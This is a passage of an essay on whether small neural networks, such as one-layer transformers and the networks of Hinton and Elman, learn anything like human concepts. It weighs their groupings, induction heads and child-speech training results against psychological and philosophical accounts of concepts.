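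The overall layout is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But all four models had the same architecture, tokenizer and corpus, so a layout that came from programmers' habits and the tokenizer's handling of spaces would be just as consistent across them as one based on ideas that people share.

### Classes of written form and a rule for any token

Seven of the eight patterns describe written form. A simple program could identify them from letters, digits, spaces and symbols, without any information about meaning. The researchers defined the patterns in advance, but they calculated the map from susceptibilities alone. The definitions therefore did not affect where the points fell, and the separation is a real finding. But colours based on written form can't show whether the model also groups words for animals or feelings.

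The researchers later noticed some finer groups in the map. "The", "to" and "and" are close together, although the eight patterns do not distinguish them from many other words. Capitalised words that start a sentence, such as "This" and "While", form another group. These groups are closer to grammatical classes, but they still reflect little of the words' meaning.

Another reason not to treat the stripes as concepts is that susceptibility describes how the heads' weights affect the prediction of a token the model does not receive as input. The six tests for a concept-like representation require an internal state that could become active when someone in a story is hungry, and a group of points on the map is therefore not such a representation.

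Those tests apply more directly to induction heads. The ablations showed that these heads affect predictions, and the same head works on "Dursley", "Potter" and random tokens. They also work on sequences that never occurred in the corpus. They therefore depend less on particular tokens than any class in the one-layer tables. This probably doesn't extend to tokens absent from training, since Lazić and colleagues found that ordinary transformers handle such tokens badly.

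An induction head detects that a token came after an earlier copy of the current one, a relation between positions that a person would call repetition. In a 2023 note on the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Olah wrote that induction heads increasingly appear in debates about whether neural networks understand anything, apparently because they are a concrete example of a network carrying out an algorithm.

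The algorithm needs no information about what the tokens mean. If a story says "the dragon was hungry", describes the dragon eating dinner, and then continues "the dragon was", an induction head still favours "hungry". One-layer story models made a similar mistake when their stories had the apple taken out of the bag a second time. The second layer makes copying far more flexible but does not by itself keep track of what has changed in the story.

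This rule could depend on more than exact repetition. Each head in the two-layer model has a size of only 32, so its matching table can't treat all 5,000 tokens as completely unrelated, and tokens with similar vectors will partly match. If "hungry" and "starving" had similar vectors, a phrase that followed one could become more likely after the other. A researcher could test this by repeating a passage with some words replaced by synonyms and others by unrelated words, then comparing how strongly the induction heads attend to the original continuations.

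## Comparing small transformers with human concept learning

An induction head can continue a repeated phrase without any information about what the words refer to, whereas a child who learns the word "dog" usually also learns what it refers to. Researchers were comparing small networks with human concept learning long before transformers existed, and work on two networks, from 1986 and 1990, raised many of the questions that people now ask about one-layer transformers.

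### A network that learned two family trees

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on two invented families, one English and one Italian. Each family has 12 members, and their family trees have the same shape. The network receives a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "aunt", and must pick out everyone who fits, here Jennifer and Margaret. With 12 relationships, there are 104 such questions.

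The person's input unit feeds six hidden units, and the relationship's unit feeds another six. Two more hidden layers, with 12 and 6 units, connect these to the 24 output units. The network has about 600 connections, several for every question. Each person has a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marks anyone as Italian, old or female.

Hinton trained the network for 1,500 passes through 100 questions and tested it on four others. It answered all four correctly in one run and three in another run with different starting weights.

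Of the six hidden units for people, one mainly separates the English from the Italians. Another encodes a person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third encodes the branch of the family. The training data doesn't label any of these features, but they help predict the answers. For example, a person's father has the same nationality and is one generation older. None of the six units encodes sex, because each relationship, such as "aunt", already determines the sex of the answer. The even-number model hardly distinguished the odd numbers for a similar reason.

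The test questions are better evidence than the labels. During training, the person in each test question had appeared only with other answers, so a simple correlation between people and answers would have favoured the wrong ones. There were only four questions, though, and the network generalised poorly when many facts were missing from its training data. In all four tests it also slightly activated the corresponding person in the other family, because it used the same units for both trees.

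Hinton avoided arguing about whether the network understands what "old" means. On his account, a unit divides the people into two sets, and the unit is good if that division helps express the regularities in the data.

### Nouns, verbs and dragons

Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, trained a network to predict the next word in a text of 10,000 short sentences. A program generated the sentences, each two or three words long, from a vocabulary of 29 words. One example is "woman smash plate". The text had 27,354 words and no punctuation. The network had 150 hidden units and received one word at a time, along with a copy of its hidden activations from the previous step, which served as its memory. After six passes through the text, its predictions were close to the true probabilities of the possible next words, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92.

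Elman averaged the hidden activations for each word over all its occurrences and arranged the averages in a tree, with similar words on neighbouring branches:

| Main branch | Smaller branches |
|---|---|
| Verbs | those that always, sometimes or never take an object |
| Animate nouns | humans, small animals, large animals |
| Inanimate nouns | food, breakable things, and others such as "book" and "rock" |

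The program filled 15 sentence patterns with words from 13 categories, so the classes were already in the data. One category, labeled aggressive, includes "monster" and "dragon", which eat people and smash plates in the sentences. Elman described the resulting branch as large animals. The network had information only about which words come before and after these words, not about size or temperament, so people supplied both labels.

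Averaging alone can also produce such a tree. Words of the same class tend to follow the same words, and the hidden activations contain traces of what came before, so the averages for those words could be similar even without learning. Elman acknowledged this problem and repeated the analysis on the individual activations, where all occurrences of each word still grouped together. A copy of the network with random weights would have been a stronger control, but he doesn't report one.

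He then replaced "man" throughout the text with a new word, "zog", and ran the trained network without further learning. "Zog" took the same place in the tree as "man". "Zog" probably used one of the network's two spare input units. If so, the weights from that unit were still random, and the match came entirely from the preceding words. The even-number model has no comparable way to place an unfamiliar number.

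Elman stated that the network has no information to connect its categories with the real world. He repeated a colleague's comparison of its task to trying to learn a language by listening to the radio.

### What psychologists and philosophers expect of a concept

Most researchers now treat concepts as mental representations rather than as abilities, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. In *Concepts*, Shea (2024) defines concepts as elements of deliberate conscious thought that a person can recombine. For example, the thought that birds fly uses the concepts of birds and flying, each of which can occur in many other thoughts.

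Four requirements come up repeatedly:

| Requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| Typicality | people judge a robin to be a better example of a bird than a penguin |
| Inference | someone who hears that a wug is a bird expects it to hatch from an egg |
| Combination | someone who knows "purple" and "penguin" understands "purple penguin" |
| Link to the world | someone who has the concept can usually recognise a bird |

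Theories differ over what a concept is. On an older view, a concept is a definition, but a definition of "bird" covers robins and penguins equally, so it doesn't explain why robins seem more typical. On other theories, people store a typical example. These theories have trouble explaining how concepts combine, because a guppy is a typical pet fish but not a typical pet or a typical fish.

Shea (2022), in *Concepts as plug & play devices*, proposes that a concept connects both to the thought it forms part of and to a more specialised store of information, such as the one a person uses to imagine a scene. To work out whether a sofa will fit through a door, a person can combine the concepts of sofa and door in a thought and then picture the sofa turning. A one-layer transformer combines vectors, but nothing in its training supplies a specialised store of this kind.

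Typicality is the easiest requirement for a network to appear to meet. A feature might respond strongly to "starving" and weakly to "peckish", which would give it a graded structure like a person's concept of hunger. But the difference could also depend on how often each word occurs in the corpus. A researcher would have to control for word frequency when comparing the activations with people's typicality ratings.

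### The argument that concepts are vectors

Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues (2024) make the strongest argument for the analogy in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*. They argue that human concepts, whatever form they take, must support similarities, features, categories, definitions and relations. They must also support theories, knowledge of procedures, and categories that a person makes up on the spot, such as things to carry out of a burning house. The paper holds that vectors can do all this and that neurons could plausibly store them.

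Some of these are simple. Two similar concepts can have vectors that point in similar directions, and a direction for size can put a mouse, a dog and an elephant in order. Combination is harder, because adding the vectors for "dog", "chased" and "cat" gives the same sum whichever animal did the chasing. Systems known as vector-symbolic architectures avoid this by binding each word to its role before adding. In one version, binding means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. Here are four invented vectors:

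| Role or word | Vector |
|---|---|
| chaser | (1, 1, 1, −1) |
| chased | (1, 1, −1, 1) |
| dog | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| cat | (1, −1, 1, −1) |

The two events now have different vectors:

dog chased cat = chaser × dog + chased × cat = (2, 0, −2, 0)

cat chased dog = chaser × cat + chased × dog = (2, 0, 2, 0)

We can find the chaser in the first event by multiplying the event's vector by the chaser vector again, which gives (2, 0, −2, 0). To measure how well this matches each animal's vector, we multiply the entries in pairs and add the products. The match is 2 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 4 for "dog" and 2 + 0 − 2 + 0 = 0 for "cat", so the chaser was the dog.

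Piantadosi and colleagues also use Church encoding, an idea from logic, to explain how vectors could have meanings. In this scheme, an element gets its meaning from what it does to other elements. "True", for example, is whatever picks the first of two options, and "false" is whatever picks the second.

This is a good reply to the objection that lists of numbers cannot be concepts. It establishes much less about any particular network, since an untrained transformer also consists of vectors. A person also designed the binding step above. To show that a one-layer story model has concepts in this sense, a researcher would have to find such operations in its weights. The unwanted "keep … in bay" in Elhage and colleagues' models suggests that a single attention head often lacks them.

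### Systematicity

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn gave the classic objection to neural networks as models of the mind in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this systematicity and explained it by supposing that thoughts have parts and a grammar, as sentences do. A neural network could represent one thought without the other, so if minds were such networks, they argued, it would be a coincidence that people who can think one can always think the other.

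Role binding shows how a network could be systematic, because any system that builds "dog chased cat" in the way shown above can also build "cat chased dog". But Fodor and Pylyshyn also asked why people are systematic. A network that learns from examples might not learn to bind roles, so defenders of such networks need to show that ordinary training reliably produces binding.

The evidence from small networks is mixed. In Elman's network, the activations for "boy" at the start and end of a sentence differ in much the same way as those for "girl", so the network treats position consistently across at least these two words. An induction head handles repetition systematically, applying one rule to many different tokens. But when Eldan and Li's one-layer story model had Jack call himself Jane, it produced the right kind of word, a name, but applied it to the wrong person.

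### Grounding and use

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Stevan Harnad objects that symbols defined only by other symbols are not linked to the world. He compares this to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-only dictionary, where each definition leads only to more Chinese words. He concludes that some basic symbols must connect to an ability to recognise things through the senses, and that other symbols can then build on them.

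One reply is that the people who wrote the text knew the world, so the relations between its words reflect some of the relations between things, unlike those in a dictionary of arbitrary signs. Another is that people learn many concepts, such as "electron", almost entirely through language. Harnad's view allows for this, since a teacher explains electrons with words that the student has already connected to experience, whereas a text-only model has no words connected to experience to start from.

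A one-layer transformer trained only on text has no link to the senses, and adding layers would not give it one. This rules out concepts if a link to the senses is part of having a concept, but not if it is only the usual way of acquiring one.

The psychologists Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy argue in *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2023) that language models depend too much on patterns in text and too little on the goals, desires and beliefs that people express with words. A person says "I'm hungry" to get food, whereas a model produces the sentence because it is likely. They say word meanings should let a speaker describe a scene, choose words to suit a goal, follow instructions, understand new combinations and change beliefs after hearing something.

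This objection is weaker for larger models because they now accept images and follow instructions. It still applies to the one-layer story models, which were poor at following instructions and keeping track of events.

### Models trained on what children hear

Training small networks on the language that children hear should be a good test of whether they learn as children do. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, used transcripts of home videos from 20 English-speaking families, filmed from the point of view of children between 6 and 36 months old. The transcripts total 2.8 million tokens and range from about 1,000 to about 726,000 tokens each. They contain only a small sample of what the children heard.

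They trained a separate model for each family, others on mixtures of families and one on all the transcripts, using two designs in two sizes each and five seeds. The models have 30 to 124 million parameters, and the largest, GPT-2 small, has 12 layers. On three of the four tests, the model has to give the better of two sentences a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The fourth compares the model's similarities between words with people's ratings, where 0 means no relationship. These are the scores for GPT-2 small:

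| Test | Average for one family | All 20 families |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 55.2% | 67.1% |
| Word similarity | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Properties of new members of a category | 50.1% | 50.5% |
| Everyday knowledge | 50.2% | 50.1% |

The third test comes closest to testing concepts. For example, it checks whether a model predicts that a made-up animal will bark when the animal is described as a kind of dog. The models did no better than chance on this test, although they had made some progress with grammar.

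One of the other models, with 119 million parameters, scored 62% on grammar after training on one family's transcript of only 3,457 tokens, and 59% after training on the largest family's transcript. A model can't learn much grammar from a few thousand tokens, so part of a score above 50% probably comes from something else, such as a preference for common words.

In *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the way adults speak to children makes grammar easier to learn. They trained eight-layer models on transcripts of adults talking to children and on equal amounts of Wikipedia text, in English, French and German. Each English corpus has 4.3 million words. Sentences in the transcripts average six words, compared with 25 in Wikipedia.

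On an existing grammar test with simple vocabulary, the English transcripts gave the better result, 76% against 69%. Part of this advantage came from questions, which make up 40% of the English transcripts. Other tests favoured Wikipedia or showed no difference. The researchers suspected that familiar words were affecting the results, so they wrote a new test of subject-verb agreement. It uses only words that occur in both texts and includes both common and rare ones. The verb stays the same while the subject changes, as in "the farmer next to the guards arrives" and "the farmers next to the guards arrives". The model's preference is:

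preference = log P(verb after the right subject) − log P(verb after the wrong subject)

A positive value counts as correct. In English, the models trained on transcripts were right 63% of the time and the Wikipedia models 72% to 75%, depending on which corpus the test words came from. The Wikipedia models also did better in French and German.

Padovani and colleagues think that a model trained on repetitive text can rely on memorised phrases, whereas varied text pushes it towards general rules. Models whose preferences depended less on word frequency tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was moderate (−0.34) and could be due to chance. If they are right, a repetitive corpus such as TinyStories is a poor source of abstract categories.

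Bazin and colleagues reviewed research on transformers and how children learn syntax. The transformers in the studies they compare have 4 to 12 layers, so none of the results comes from a one- or two-layer transformer. On a standard grammar test, the best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%.

The models did much worse on the constructions that linguists consider most revealing. To turn "the boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front: "Is the boy who is smiling happy?" A learner that relied on word order alone might move the first "is" and get "Is the boy who smiling is happy?" Children learn the correct rule, but transformers trained on 9.6 million words of children's conversations tended towards the word-order rule.

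Bazin and colleagues also found no consistent effect from the share of child-directed speech in the training text. They argue that a good model of a child should respond to more childlike conditions, so these models and children probably compute differently. The finding is weaker than it sounds because, in one comparison they rely on, the models trained on transcripts and on Wikipedia both scored 61%, which is so close to chance that a real difference could be hard to detect. Bazin and colleagues add that children may use information missing from transcripts, such as whether the speaker is their caregiver.

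### Similar groups do not imply similar mechanisms

A table of word counts, Elman's recurrent network and a transformer can all separate nouns from verbs. Since three different procedures produce the same groups, a network that groups words as people do may not learn as people do, and we can't infer from the groups which procedure a child uses.

Hinton made a similar point about his own network. Its training method sends error signals backwards through the same connections that carry activity forwards, which is unlike anything known to happen in the brain. He presented the network to show what this kind of learning can achieve, not to describe the brain.

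If models and children learned words in the same order, that would be stronger evidence, since two learners that use different methods are less likely to find the same words difficult. Feng and colleagues tested this with parents' reports of which words their children could say. They estimated the age at which half of children say each word, then checked whether models predict the early words more easily. The models' probabilities were related to these ages, but predicted them no better than a count of how often each word occurs.

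### What a network can learn and what a child does learn

Elman also trained a small network on 4,963 letters, made from 200 sentences with no spaces between the words. Its prediction error was high at the start of each word and fell as the word went on, so letter sequences alone contain clues about where words begin. The result shows that a learner can find these clues without knowing about words in advance.

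Elman warned against treating this as a model of how children learn words. A child hears a word in a situation, often with the thing it names in view, so the child may hardly need the statistics of its sounds. A network's success shows that a source of information is enough to produce a result, but only experiments with children can show whether they use that information.

The network must also learn under conditions no more favorable than the child's. TinyStories doesn't meet this requirement, because it has far more words than a young child hears, and language models wrote them. Finding a category in a one-layer model trained on TinyStories is therefore weak evidence that a child could learn the same category from the language at home. Feng and colleagues used much more realistic transcripts, but their models learned only some grammar from them and almost nothing about categories or the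 world.

Bazin and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about the old dispute over whether children are born with knowledge of grammar. Results from models trained on realistic amounts of text have not settled whether a learner can acquire syntax without such knowledge.

### What a network's failure proves

The reverse argument is that if a network didn't learn something, nobody could learn it from text. This is usually the weakest of the three inferences, because the failure may be due to the network, the amount of text or the kind of text.

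Feng and colleagues also trained the same designs on 10 million to 200 million words of artificial conversations between children and adults, written by GPT-4. Scores on all four tests rose steadily, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of words. The failure on categories and everyday knowledge was therefore not a limit of text in general, or even of these models. Padovani and colleagues' Wikipedia models had the same design and the same amount of text as the models that did worse on agreement, so neither factor explains the worse results.

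Failures of one-layer transformers prove even less about text, since a second layer can be enough to remove them, as it is with induction.

To show that text itself limits what can be learned, an argument must apply to every learner. In the corpus of four sentences about a cat and a dog that ran and sat, swapping the words "cat" and "dog" gives the same four sentences, so no learner without prior knowledge of the animals could work out from this corpus which word refers to the one that barks. Harnad uses the example of a dictionary to make a similar claim about language as a whole, but that claim is much harder to prove because real words have far more distinctive patterns of use.

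### Why neuroscientists use toy models

Tiny networks can still be useful for studying minds. *Not playing around*, a neuroscience essay in The Transmitter, argues that very small models are valuable because they leave so much out. It compares huge models to the map in a Jorge Luis Borges story, which was useless because it was as large as the kingdom it showed.

The essay's main example is Centaur, a language model that researchers used to imitate people in simple psychology experiments, such as pressing a button for one colour but not another. Centaur has more than 70 billion parameters, about 1,000 times the number of connections between neurons in a fruit fly. Networks with one to four neurons can solve many of these tasks. Researchers can learn more about what such a task requires from these tiny networks than from Centaur, because they can inspect every part of them.

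Toy models can also expose faults in a method. In one study described by The Transmitter, researchers used a network with a single hidden neuron to show that removing one neuron or connection at a time can give a false picture of how a network works. They developed a way to remove parts in combination and later applied it to a model with 56 billion parameters. The same criticism applies to ablations of single heads and features in small transformers.

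The essay acknowledges that some things appear only in larger systems, such as the progression from edges to shapes to whole objects in deep vision networks. If abstract concepts also appear only in larger systems, a one-layer model would be the wrong place to look for them, but it would still be useful for testing what a single ingredient contributes. Elman suggested giving a network information about its surroundings along with the sentences. To test this, a researcher could train two one-layer models on the same children's stories, give one of them a few tokens describing each scene, and check whether that model separates "happy" from "sad" more clearly.
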